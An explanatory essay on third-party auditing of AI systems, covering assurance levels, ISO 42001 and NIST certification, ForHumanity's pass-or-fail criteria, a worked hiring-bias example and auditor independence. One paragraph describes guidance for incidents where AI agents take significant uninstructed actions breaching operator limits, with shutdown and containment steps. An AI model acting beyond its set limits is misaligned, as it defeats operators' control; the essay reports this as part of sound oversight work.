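# Third-party AI auditing against risk-management standards: what independent assurance can and cannot reveal

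## What a third-party AI audit is

In a third-party AI audit, an outsider with no stake in the result checks whether an AI system or the company behind it meets stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. Some companies commission such audits to reassure their customers, and a few laws now require them. The practice is young, and people use its terms inconsistently. Most of its ideas come from accountancy, where outsiders have examined company books since the nineteenth century.

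Workday, which sells software for managing staff and money to more than 11,000 organisations, is a typical case. Its products include AI tools that screen job applications. An employer considering them cannot see how Workday built them, and without an outside check would have only the company's word that it manages the risks well. In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced that two outside firms had examined its AI governance programme. Schellman certified the programme to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, attested that the programme was in line with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Workday said it sought both checks voluntarily, to give customers confidence in how it develops AI. Dayforce, another seller of personnel software, has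 announced the same two checks.

### Three parties, not two

Accountants have defined the roles in such an arrangement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets their general rules for checking anything other than past financial accounts. Every engagement under these rules has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. In AI auditing this party is called the auditee, and here the auditee is Workday. The practitioner, or auditor, gathers evidence and draws a conclusion. The intended users rely on the report to help them make decisions, as Workday's customers do when choosing software. The audit gives these users assurance, which is justified confidence in something they cannot check for themselves.

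The auditee may commission the audit and may be one of the users, but not the only one. The auditor cannot be the auditee, a user or the party that commissions the audit. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, likewise allows the auditee, the users or both to hire the auditor, as long as the auditor can demonstrate independence. Workday picked its own assessors, which ICAEW's rules allow.

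Job applicants fit this scheme badly. A person whom the software screens out may have more at stake than the employer, but makes no decision based on the audit report and may never hear of it. ICAEW describes users as the parties affected by the auditee's activities, which might include applicants. But it also tells auditors to accept work for unidentified readers only if they can picture a typical reader, because otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria are suitable. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the ranking was fair, but criteria chosen for an employer could instead cover whether the supplier keeps good records and responds to complaints.

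Consulting has only two parties, the adviser and the client. The IAASB describes a consultant's work as generally for the client's use and benefit alone, and the two parties agree on its scope. An auditor, by contrast, decides which procedures to carry out and may need to do more if something unexpected turns up. A company that gets poor advice on its hiring software is harmed by it and can find another adviser, but a poor audit misleads people who are not the auditor's clients.

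The Institute of Internal Auditors' *IPPF Standards 2017* made the same distinction, under which assurance involves three parties and consulting involves two. The Institute has since dropped that wording, explaining that its newer standards put less emphasis on the distinction. Internal auditors work for the organisations they examine, and one person may well do both assurance and consulting. The distinction still matters for outside auditors. ICAEW warns that a practitioner who first helps a company prepare may end up reviewing their own work.

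### Audits and their neighbours

Audits are called first-, second- or third-party according to the auditor's relationship to the system being audited. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own system. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, write that these internal audits have good uses, such as improving a product before release, but that outsiders do not find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's system. For example, an employer might run Workday's software on last year's applications before signing a contract. The employer has good reason to be strict, but it is checking for its own purposes and does not have to report its findings to anyone else. A third-party auditor neither built the system nor uses it, and reports for the benefit of others.

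Third parties can still differ a good deal in how much freedom they have. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) places assessments on a scale according to who controls which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask and how much becomes public. Self-assessment is at the bottom. In the middle, a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider verifies a system's characteristics or a company's practices. Schellman and Coalfire seem to belong here. At the top, assessors can investigate whatever they like and describe their findings as they see fit. ProPublica's journalists, whose work Verma and colleagues cite, did this when they reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on how likely they are to reoffend.

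Bogen also finds that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. An evaluation is a test of what a system does or can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Under either definition, an evaluation need not end in a verdict. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to draw harmful output from the system or find its vulnerabilities. Bogen points out that it can mean searching for unforeseen harms, which needs a wide variety of testers with few restrictions, or testing one safeguard, which may work better with specialists and a detailed protocol.

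An audit may draw on evaluations and red-teaming, but it adds a set of criteria and a conclusion about whether the evidence meets them. For example, a laboratory's finding that a model gave usable answers to 8 of 100 dangerous questions is an evaluation result. It can support an audit verdict once a criterion sets the maximum acceptable number of such answers.

An audit can lead to certification. A certification body audits against a scheme and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. Accreditation is an official body's recognition that the certification body itself is competent and impartial. In its announcement, Workday calls its ISO result both a certification and an accreditation, but strictly speaking it is only a certification.

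### Process, performance and claims

Audits also differ in what they examine. ISO 42001 is a standard for a management system, roughly the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation directs its AI work. Workday says Schellman certified its programme and Coalfire evaluated its AI processes. An auditor with such a task might check whether the company has a procedure for finding bias, whether staff follow it and whether anyone acts on the results. This is separate from measuring how biased the product is. Workday adds that the two evaluations validated its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing", but a commitment to run tests does not show how the software scored. The two evaluations also differ in coverage. Workday's compliance page ties the ISO certificate to a named list of products and the NIST attestation to the company as a whole.

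Such an audit can leave open whether a company's software discriminates, as a lawsuit against Workday illustrates. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Workday discriminated. The two outside checks, as Workday describes them, could not rule out discrimination either, because the assessors looked at how the company manages its AI rather than at what the software did to applicants.

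Somebody would have to test the software to answer Mobley's question. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a post by the advocacy group Fathom, contrasts an "independent crash-test of the product" with an audit of "a company's paperwork". The contrast slightly undervalues the paperwork, because a test describes only the version tested, while the company's procedures affect whether anyone will notice a fault in the next one. Brundage and colleagues add that AI companies run many models at once, so an auditor can be right about the flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the firm.

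The auditor can also check what a company has claimed. The IAASB distinguishes between attestation and direct engagements. In an attestation engagement, someone else does the measuring and the auditor decides whether the resulting statement is free of serious error. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify claims such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. But a company can pass this kind of check easily if it claims very little. In their example, a developer claims only that it thought about safety before release. They therefore want auditors to hold frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to outside standards as well as to their own statements.

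Policymakers have not agreed on what an audit should assess either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes current proposals, including audits of particular uses of AI, private organisations that certify models against specific claims or requirements, and a government body that approves systems before release. It warns that a badly designed regime could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

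### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, by how much engagement risk the auditor accepts. The IAASB defines engagement risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, which means, roughly, wrong by enough to matter to its users. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. In the IAASB's specimen wording, the entity "has complied, in all material respects," with the relevant law. Under limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work and reports in the negative that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity has not complied.

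The negative sentence may rest on little more than interviews with staff and a comparison of figures, though a hurried reader could take the two sentences to mean the same thing. The auditor may examine fewer items, use quarterly instead of monthly data, and do little or no testing of the company's controls. For an AI developer, limited assurance might mean asking the safety team whether it tests every release and reading some of its reports, while reasonable assurance would require rerunning the tests on a sample of releases. The IAASB requires only that limited assurance raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", and lets it range from there to just short of reasonable assurance. Because this range is so wide, the auditor's report has to summarise the work done, and a reader who skips that summary cannot tell how much confidence to place in the conclusion.

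Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test samples, internal controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB says practitioners ordinarily cannot quantify the level of assurance they have reached. It also bars auditors from giving a clean conclusion, whether the assurance is reasonable or limited, if one of the parties has prevented them from obtaining necessary evidence.

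The two levels are also used outside financial accounts. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, explains how they apply to companies' sustainability reports. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. They call the lowest step limited assurance, equate the second with reasonable assurance, and reserve the upper two for audits that try to detect deception by the company.

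### The model from financial auditing

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, argues that AI auditing should fully copy financial auditing. Its essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes how financial auditors apply public rules that neither they nor the company controls, so companies in the same position should get the same answer. These auditors are trained, give an outside opinion, and face liability if they certify a company that does not comply, so other people don't have to check the company themselves. ForHumanity wants the same for AI, with training and an exam for auditors, and had drafted more than 3,400 lines of criteria by the time of the essay. The third party it has in mind is "society", a far wider group than the typical user whom ICAEW wants auditors to consider, and one that clearly includes the job applicant.

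The analogy with financial auditing has much in its favor. Modern financial auditing developed in the nineteenth century as foreign investors funded American railroads, and those investors were in much the same position as buyers of AI products today. Auditors read confidential records and release only a conclusion, so a company can show that it meets a standard without revealing its secrets, which it could not do by publishing the records. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks, to a set of financial statements, and safety and security measures to the internal controls that a financial auditor tests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification could give them one.

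Financial auditing has its own failures. Brundage and colleagues note that it has a weak record on deliberate fraud, that it has drifted towards box-ticking, and that the public expects more of auditors than they promise. Auditors can also have conflicts of interest, as in the notorious case of Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen. ForHumanity answers that Enron was an extreme outlier among thousands of uneventful audits. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an uneventful audit may mean that the books were sound or that the auditor missed something.

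The analogy is weakest on measurement, though. Accounts have a common unit, money, and long-established rules for what counts as revenue or debt. Accountants still argue over valuations, but within a shared framework. Verma and colleagues observe that AI auditing has no comparable stock of standard tools, metrics and expertise. According to the IAASB, the conclusion of any audit without suitable criteria is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it has resolved and another by repeat purchases.

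Fairness in hiring is even harder to judge. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the software selects exactly those people. It passes a criterion that compares error rates, because it makes no mistakes about either group, but fails one that requires similar selection rates, because it advances men at one and a half times the rate of women. The auditor cannot determine from this evidence which criterion to apply. For the most serious risks from frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues call novel and poorly characterised, an auditor may have no past cases to count.

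Under the IAASB's rules, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, the lower level, because the level of assurance reflects how much work the auditor did, not the quality of the criteria. An auditor who discovers partway through that the criteria are unsuitable should consider withdrawing, and one who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

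## From a risk-management standard to a pass-or-fail verdict

An audit needs suitable criteria, and most guidance on managing AI risk does not provide them. Two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it has met a duty to "identify and treat foreseeable risks." Someone has to break that duty down into requirements that an auditor can judge as met or unmet. ForHumanity has published a procedure for doing this that is detailed enough to follow from the first contract to the loss of a certificate. The better-known standards are less specific, and NIST made its own that way deliberately.

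### The standards in late 2026

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the voluntary guide used in Coalfire's attestation for Workday, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities of the whole organisation, and the other three can apply to particular systems. A company that sells hiring software would map its risks by working out who uses the software and whom it could harm. It would measure those risks by testing, and manage them by prioritising and addressing them. The framework also describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness.

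NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector to take up "in varying degrees and capacities", not for certification. It sets no minimum, so a company that adopts a quarter of it has used it as intended. According to Modulos' *NIST AI RMF*, a guide from a seller of AI governance software, NIST certifies no organisations or products against the framework. Private bodies now offer certification instead. Luminos.AI, another software seller, announced in *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified* (2026) that it was the first company to earn a certificate from the Ethical Tech Project, which built its scheme on NIST's framework. Whoever draws up such a scheme has to decide how much of the framework a company must adopt to pass, and another scheme could set a different threshold.

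An attestation against version 1.0 describes alignment with a text that NIST is now revising. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's status page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for operators of critical infrastructure.

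ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind Workday's certificate, does support certification. ISO and its partner, the IEC, published it in December 2023. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, a company that follows the standard has to decide who is responsible for its AI, weigh the risks, keep a record of its decisions, check how its systems perform and deal with any problems. Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the requirements for these bodies. In January 2026 the UK's accreditation service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI). AWS, Google and Microsoft have certificates that cover part of what they do.

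BSI describes how it certified Umony, a software company. The work began with defining the scope. Specialists then did a pre-assessment to find improvements before the formal audit. The audit had two stages and concentrated on risk assessment, impact assessment, controls and evidence. By convention, the first stage of such an audit covers documents and readiness, and the second covers whether staff do what the documents describe. The company sets its own AI policy and decides which risks it will accept. The auditor checks that the company has a working method for deciding, so two certified companies may tolerate very different amounts of harm.

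IBM reports that Schellman completed IBM's ISO 42001 certification in under three months and found no non-conformities (requirements that IBM had failed to meet). IBM presents this as a sign of mature governance. That may be right, but a large company with an established compliance department could also get this result if the requirements were easy for it to meet.

Europe has added a more specialised standard, EN 18286:2026, which BSI says is for companies that put "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market, a legal category that includes most hiring software. The EU AI Act requires these companies to run a quality management system but does not set out the details, so the European Commission asked the standards bodies to do so.

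Frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. A framework typically names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give real help with building biological weapons, and describes the tests and safeguards the company will apply as its models approach those capabilities. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it, so an audit against it has the weakness that Brundage and colleagues see in checking a company's own claims.

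In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published some guidance for these companies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI", though NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the risk framework under its old name.) The practices run from technical controls and monitoring to shutting down an agent, checking its containment before restarting it and notifying the government. They apply to incidents in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set. An auditor could easily check whether a company notified the government of an incident, but it is harder to settle whether an action was significant enough to count as one.

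### How ForHumanity writes its criteria

ForHumanity believes an auditor should be able to answer every criterion with "compliant" or "non-compliant". Ryan Carrier founded the organization in 2016, and it began writing about independent audits of AI a year later. He was still the only person in it in March 2020. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) reports more than 3,200 contributors. ("AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.) In AI Data Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, Carrier says the contributors have drafted more than 7,000 controls and other measures against risk.

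Volunteers do much of this drafting. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* explains that anyone may join and comment on the rules word by word until ForHumanity locks the text. One group has met weekly since April 2021 to work through successive versions of the EU AI Act, and ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* describes separate schemes for companies that provide AI systems and companies that deploy them. ForHumanity's *Projects* lists further schemes for data protection, hiring tools, online safety, disability and cybersecurity, which build on a general governance scheme called CORE.

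ForHumanity wants whoever writes the criteria to be independent of the firms that audit against them. But ForHumanity is not fully separate from audit firms itself, because Shea Brown, the head of the audit firm BABL AI, joined its board (BABL AI, 2024).

### The contract and the plan

Under ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), an audit begins with a contract between the auditee and a certification body. The contract fixes the target of evaluation, which the auditee defines. In ForHumanity's example, which concerns personal data, the auditee names the system and draws a diagram of how data enters, moves through and leaves it. The auditee also marks where the processing begins and ends, identifies the AI component, and states the legal basis and physical location of the processing. If it leaves out a neighbouring system, it must justify the boundary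 in writing. The definition must not mislead the people whose data the system handles.

ForHumanity's *UK GDPR*, which describes its scheme for British data-protection law, states more bluntly that the auditor examines only what the contract covers and that the auditee is responsible for having every necessary system audited. Suppose a seller of hiring software includes its CV-ranking model in the contract but omits the chat assistant that turns some applicants away before they can submit a CV. The seller would have to show the assistant in the diagram and explain the omission. The auditor could object that the boundary is misleading, but would not examine the assistant.

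ForHumanity limits this freedom by making some certificates depend on others. A company whose system uses personal data must obtain certification under both the EU AI Act scheme and the GDPR scheme within the same 12 months if it wants the AI Act certificate. (The GDPR is the EU's data-protection law, and the UK has its own version.) In the UK scheme, an AI component from an outside supplier needs a separate certificate. These rules stop a company from certifying only the easier part of its legal duties, but a company may have to wait for its supplier's certificate before it can get its own.

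The certification body then writes a certification plan. It names the participants and their roles, confirms the body's authority and impartiality, and identifies the laws that apply. It also lists the documents the auditor expects to see, the dates of any physical tests, and the access the auditor will need, such as permission to scan the company's network. The last step in the plan is a closing meeting, where the auditor presents the report and issues either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. ForHumanity wants all this in writing so that someone else can audit the audit. But an auditee who knows which documents the auditor expects and when the tests will happen can prepare for both.

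### What satisfies a criterion

Each criterion contains "shall", "should" or "may", and the verb determines what the company has to do. "Shall" marks a requirement. ForHumanity uses it for legal duties and for protections it considers non-negotiable, as long as compliance is feasible. A company that fails a single requirement gets no certificate. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can satisfy either by following it or by documenting that it has accepted the risk of not doing so and why it finds that risk tolerable. "May" marks a free choice, and the company only has to record what it chose, with the pros and cons.

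The condition that compliance must be feasible matters most for new risks. If nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably safe in some respect, ForHumanity's definition does not allow a "shall" criterion that demands it. Under ForHumanity's UK GDPR scheme, however, a system cannot pass if its autonomy prevents the operators from stopping its data processing or from deleting personal data on request.

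Whatever the verb, the company has to produce documents. ForHumanity requires that decision-makers see an unbiased account of the arguments on each side, though it does not expect them to have perfect knowledge. The company must keep minutes of the debate, record how much risk will remain and show that it carried out its decisions. An Algorithmic Risk Committee and an Ethics Committee make many of these decisions. A small firm can give a committee's duties to one senior officer, but the certification report should then note that this arrangement is riskier and less mature.

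ForHumanity assigns each criterion a type of evidence. There are six types, shown here with illustrations from an imaginary audit of hiring software.

| Type of evidence | What the auditor examines | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A signed agreement | A clause that binds a supplier to delete applicants' data on request |
| Correspondence | Past letters or emails | Emails in which the risk committee orders a repair |
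| Internal log, register or database | Records, with proof that they are authentic | The company's register of risks |
| Internal procedure manual | Detailed, current instructions | The steps staff follow when a rejected applicant complains |
| Public disclosure document | Something the company has published | A notice telling applicants that software ranks them |
| Physical testing | Records of past events, a live demonstration or a technical test | A recruiter overriding a ranking while the auditor watches |

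A general policy statement does not count as proof that the company has put the policy into practice. Procedures must be detailed enough to show that they are complete, up to date and in use. Even so, five of the six types of evidence are documents or records, and the sixth, "physical testing", can be too. It allows an auditor to inspect network traffic to see whether it is encrypted, or to watch staff restore a system from a backup, which is closer to the crash test that Fathom contrasts with paperwork. But the certification body may instead read records of how the company handled earlier requests.

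The certification body can replace the type of evidence listed for a criterion with one that gives more assurance, but not with one that gives less. An auditor can therefore accept a company's log of fairness tests or, if they doubt it, could run the software on sample applications.

### Reports, warnings and withdrawal

At the end of the audit, the certification body writes one report for the company and another for the public. The report covers the scope, the dates of inspection, the exact software and hardware versions inspected, any departures from the plan, the evidence retained and issues to consider. If the company has failed, the report also lists the deficiencies. Under ForHumanity's rules, local law determines what the public version must disclose, so a rejected applicant in a country with weak disclosure rules might learn little more than that the company has a certificate.

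The company may also display a logo. ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards* places the logo on the front of packaging, where it must be readable but smaller than the product's brand. Under these standards, companies should not use the logo to endorse a product, because it stands only for compliance with the audit process. Shoppers who see it on the front of a box will probably take it as an endorsement.

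A certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. This is stricter than the UK GDPR, which allows up to three years (*Article 42 Certification*). A significant change in a system's scope, nature, context or purpose calls for an updated certificate sooner. ForHumanity's examples of events that may require recertification are a change in who controls the company, a complaint, a regulator's intervention and a concern raised by ForHumanity itself. They do not include a new version of the model, so someone has to judge whether an update changes the system enough to require an updated certificate.

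If a certified company falls short of the requirements, the certification body can send a written warning that sets a deadline and the expected remedy, or it can withdraw the certificate. It can choose either response for five problems: lost documentation, lapsed monitoring, a missed performance threshold, a data breach, and drift in what the system does or how the company uses it. Fraud, regulatory action and successful civil litigation can also lead to withdrawal. A lawsuit like Derek Mobley's against Workday would have to succeed to meet the litigation ground, although a complaint alone might lead to recertification.

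Certification bodies and auditees can appeal to ForHumanity if they think a criterion needs changing or suspending. ForHumanity's executive director considers what is best for humanity, what helps the auditee reduce its risks and what limits the certification body's own. People whom the AI system assesses cannot appeal to ForHumanity, which expects governments to handle the public's concerns.

### A worked example

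The duty to "identify and treat foreseeable risks" could become three criteria. They illustrate the form and do not come from ForHumanity's catalogues.

1. The Algorithmic Risk Committee shall record every foreseeable risk in a register, with its likelihood, its severity and the reasons for both ratings.
2. The organisation shall treat every risk that it rates medium or high, and shall record when it completed the treatment.
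3. The organisation should consult people whom the system may affect before it settles the ratings.

The auditor would check the first by comparing the register with the committee's minutes. The auditor could check the second by picking several treatments from the register and asking staff to demonstrate them. Either letters to and from the people consulted or a signed note explaining why the company accepted the risk of consulting nobody would satisfy the third.

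Suppose a company's software ranks applicants by their CVs. The committee recognises that it might mark people down for employment gaps, which illness and raising children often cause. It tests the software on 1,000 old applications for graduate jobs and finds that two people wrongly lost out because of a gap. Under the company's rules, a problem that affects fewer than 1% of applicants is a low risk. Two in 1,000 is 0.2%, so the committee rates the risk low, writes down its reasoning and orders no treatment. It also notes that the problem is too rare to justify consulting applicants.

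The company passes all three criteria. The register has the risk, the ratings and the reasons. The second criterion does not apply to a low risk, and the note satisfies the third.

But only 20 of the 1,000 graduates had a gap in their employment, and the software wrongly rejected two of them, or 10%. A hospital then buys the software to hire nurses, and 300 of every 1,000 applicants have gaps. At the same error rate, the software wrongly rejects 30 of them, or 3% of all applicants. That is fifteen times the committee's figure and well above its own limit for a low risk. Two cases out of 20 are also too few to establish a reliable rate, which the committee should have noticed. Nobody lied and the paperwork was complete, but the committee had tested the software on a group with far fewer employment gaps than the hospital's applicants.

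A good auditor might have caught this. ForHumanity gives its auditors guidance on whether evidence is sufficient, and an auditor who knew something about recruitment could have found the committee's reasons too weak. Monitoring after release might also have helped, since a company that misses its own thresholds risks a warning. But that would only work if the hospital counted wrongful rejections, which are hard to spot because those applicants never get an interview.

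A tighter criterion would have caught the mistake more reliably. It could require the share of people with employment gaps in the test data to be within five percentage points of their share among real applicants. The company would have failed, with 2% in the test data and 30% among applicants. But the drafter would have had to think of employment gaps beforehand, and the next company's software may mishandle foreign degrees instead, which this criterion wouldn't catch.

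### Are yes-or-no criteria a good idea?

ForHumanity argues mainly that binary criteria give auditors and companies certainty. It says vague criteria make auditors overcautious, because an auditor who is liable for a wrong certificate will presume non-compliance whenever the rule is unclear. An auditor anxious to keep a client, however, might resolve the same doubt the other way. With binary criteria, a company knows in advance what it must do and can build compliance into its product. Carrier says in the AI Data Analytics Network interview that an auditor can tell a company "you did it or you did not comply with certainty". ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems* adds that such criteria can create public trust when combined with regular mandatory audits.

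This certainty extends only to the question in the criterion. In the example, the auditor can be sure that the register contains reasons for rating the risk low, but judging whether the rating was right takes someone who understands both recruitment and statistics. Even the finding about the register is less certain than Carrier suggests, since no audit gives more than reasonable assurance.

ForHumanity's audits still require judgement. A company passes a "shall" criterion by "sufficient satisfaction" of its requirements, and the auditor decides what is sufficient. If the contract provides for it, the auditor can also grade compliance as sufficient or mature, rather than giving only a yes-or-no answer. Carrier concedes in the same interview that there are many grey areas because so much depends on each system's use and context. Two auditors working from ForHumanity's rules should disagree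 less often than two working from NIST's framework, but they could still disagree about our imaginary company.

The second argument is that every company answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare companies. This holds for the "shall" criteria of one scheme in one country. It is weaker for the "should" criteria, because a company that consults hundreds of applicants and one that explains why it consulted none can end up with the same certificate. It is even weaker across borders, because ForHumanity adapts its criteria to local law. By its own account, ForHumanity supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not hold that principle. A hiring tool could then be certified in one country with a practice that would disqualify it in another. ForHumanity accepts this because it thinks elected governments should decide such questions.

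A single verdict also doesn't distinguish a company that fails one "shall" criterion from one that fails fifty, since both get a letter of non-compliance. Each company receives a list of its deficiencies, so the result is more useful to the company than to anyone comparing it with its competitors.

When everything is left to judgement, a company can follow NIST's framework, reach a foolish conclusion about its risks and still say truthfully that it uses the framework. Binary criteria at least force the company to write the conclusion down, give reasons and put someone's name to it. They work best for things a company either did or did not do, such as testing a model before release or repairing a fault by the date it promised. These are worth checking because a careless company may well skip them.

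A pass-or-fail verdict is much less suited to questions of degree, such as how likely a harm is and how much of it is tolerable. These questions take judgement, and under a binary scheme the people who draft the criteria and the auditee's own committee do most of that judging before the auditor arrives. One remedy would be to add a specialist's short opinion on whether the company's most important risk ratings are plausible. Companies would argue with such opinions, and some auditors would be reluctant to sign them. But a specialist reviewing the hiring software's risk ratings would probably have asked who the 1,000 applicants were.

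### Approvals and certificates so far

ForHumanity wants governments to approve its criteria, and data-protection law provides a way to seek that approval. *Certification schemes*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the UK process. The ICO approves a scheme's criteria, and an accredited certification body then assesses organisations and issues the certificates. ForHumanity has submitted its UK GDPR scheme to the ICO and lists its status as "in progress".

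The first five approvals went to schemes other than ForHumanity's. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog approves certification scheme for legal services providers processing personal data*, one covers legal services, one the disposal of IT equipment and one training providers, while two cover age checks and children's privacy online. ForHumanity's scheme is not among the three listed under the letters A to H in the ICO register.

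ForHumanity has also submitted a scheme to the European authorities for organisations that decide how and why to use personal data. When ForHumanity had about 2,200 members, Carrier told the AI Data Analytics Network that approval might take another six to twelve months. Carrier said it would be the first GDPR certification scheme for AI systems. There is no sign of approval in *Certificeringsmekanismer og databeskyttelsesmærkninger og -mærker*, the Danish version of the European Data Protection Board's public register. None of its fourteen entries for certification schemes, from owners such as TÜV NORD and BDO Austria, is ForHumanity's.

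Approval can require extensive revision. PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification* reported that the board made 26 recommendations for changes to TÜV NORD's scheme in July 2025. That scheme is now on the register. Approval of ForHumanity's criteria would mean only that they are a sound test of compliance with data-protection law. The UK scheme does not cover AI systems that process no personal data, even if they pose other dangers.

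There also appears to be no public record of any company or AI system being certified under a ForHumanity scheme. The certificates ForHumanity advertises go to people who pass its exams. Private certificates for companies or systems may exist, because ForHumanity's procedure allows for criteria that no regulator has approved, and Carrier says that many groups license the rules, some of them to become compliant themselves. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how many companies fail a ForHumanity audit or how the systems that pass perform afterwards.

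## Keeping builders, advisers and auditors apart

The committee that rated the employment-gap problem a low risk worked for the company that had built the hiring software. Auditing schemes keep builders, advisers and auditors apart because people misjudge their own work, and a colleague or hired consultant may misjudge it in the same way. But the people furthest from a system usually know the least about it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to address this by moving outside evaluators into the company.

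### Why designers are poor judges of their own work

A design team's tests tend to rest on the same assumptions as its design. A team that pictures the typical applicant as a new graduate will design for graduates and test on graduates' CVs. Repeating that test would not show how the system handles nurses' CVs.

The team has also put a lot of work into the system by the time anyone tests it. Past work should not affect the decision about what to do next, but people find it hard to ignore. Developers who have spent a year on a ranking model will be inclined to patch a fault and call what remains tolerable, where a newcomer might scrap the model. A serious fault can also delay a release, so a tester who has found nothing in 1,000 applications has little reason to try another 1,000.

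ForHumanity calls self-assessment "useful but insufficient". Its first remedy is the company's own risk and ethics committees, which it expects to reduce sunk-cost bias and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. It describes the merit of committees as "widely understood" and gives no figures for it. It also admits that one person can dominate a committee and that members can become an echo chamber.

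### The layers of separation

In a large company, an AI system may pass through five groups before the public hears a verdict on it.

| Group | Answers to | What it adds | Why it may miss a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Its product managers | The closest knowledge of the system | Its tests share the design's assumptions |
| Risk and ethics committees | Senior management | Views from law, ethics and security | They rely on the developers' account |
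| Internal audit | Usually the board | A check on whether the developers and committees did their work | It has the same employer |
| Outside adviser | The company, as a client | Experience of other companies | It wants the client to pass and to hire it again |
| Outside auditor | The people who rely on the report | A verdict that the company did not write | It knows the system least and sees only what the contract covers |

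ForHumanity wants members of an ethics committee to support the company's moral framework even if they disagree with part of it. Such a committee can notice when a product breaks the company's principles, but it would find it hard to object to the principles themselves.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an auditor's distance from the auditee on a scale of 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the auditee pays gets 2. To get 3, an auditor needs enforceable rights of access, and somebody other than the auditee must appoint and pay it. They put most third-party audits of algorithms at 2.

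### ForHumanity's rules for advisers and auditors

ForHumanity's *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* also takes its division of roles from financial auditing. It calls the outside adviser a pre-audit service provider. The adviser has a private contract with the company, tells it what to fix and may sell it ready-made compliance software. The adviser guarantees nothing and, unlike the auditor, is not liable for a false claim of compliance. A firm may advise some clients and audit others, and a single type of ForHumanity licence covers both jobs.

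ForHumanity bars an auditor from advising its audit client, selling it any other service, or taking any payment from it beyond reasonable audit fees. It draws this principle from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the Enron scandal. The ban covers pre-audit work, which includes assessment, remediation and anything else meant to help a company comply. The pre-assessment Umony had before BSI's formal audit would probably count, so under ForHumanity's rules a firm other than BSI would have had to do it.

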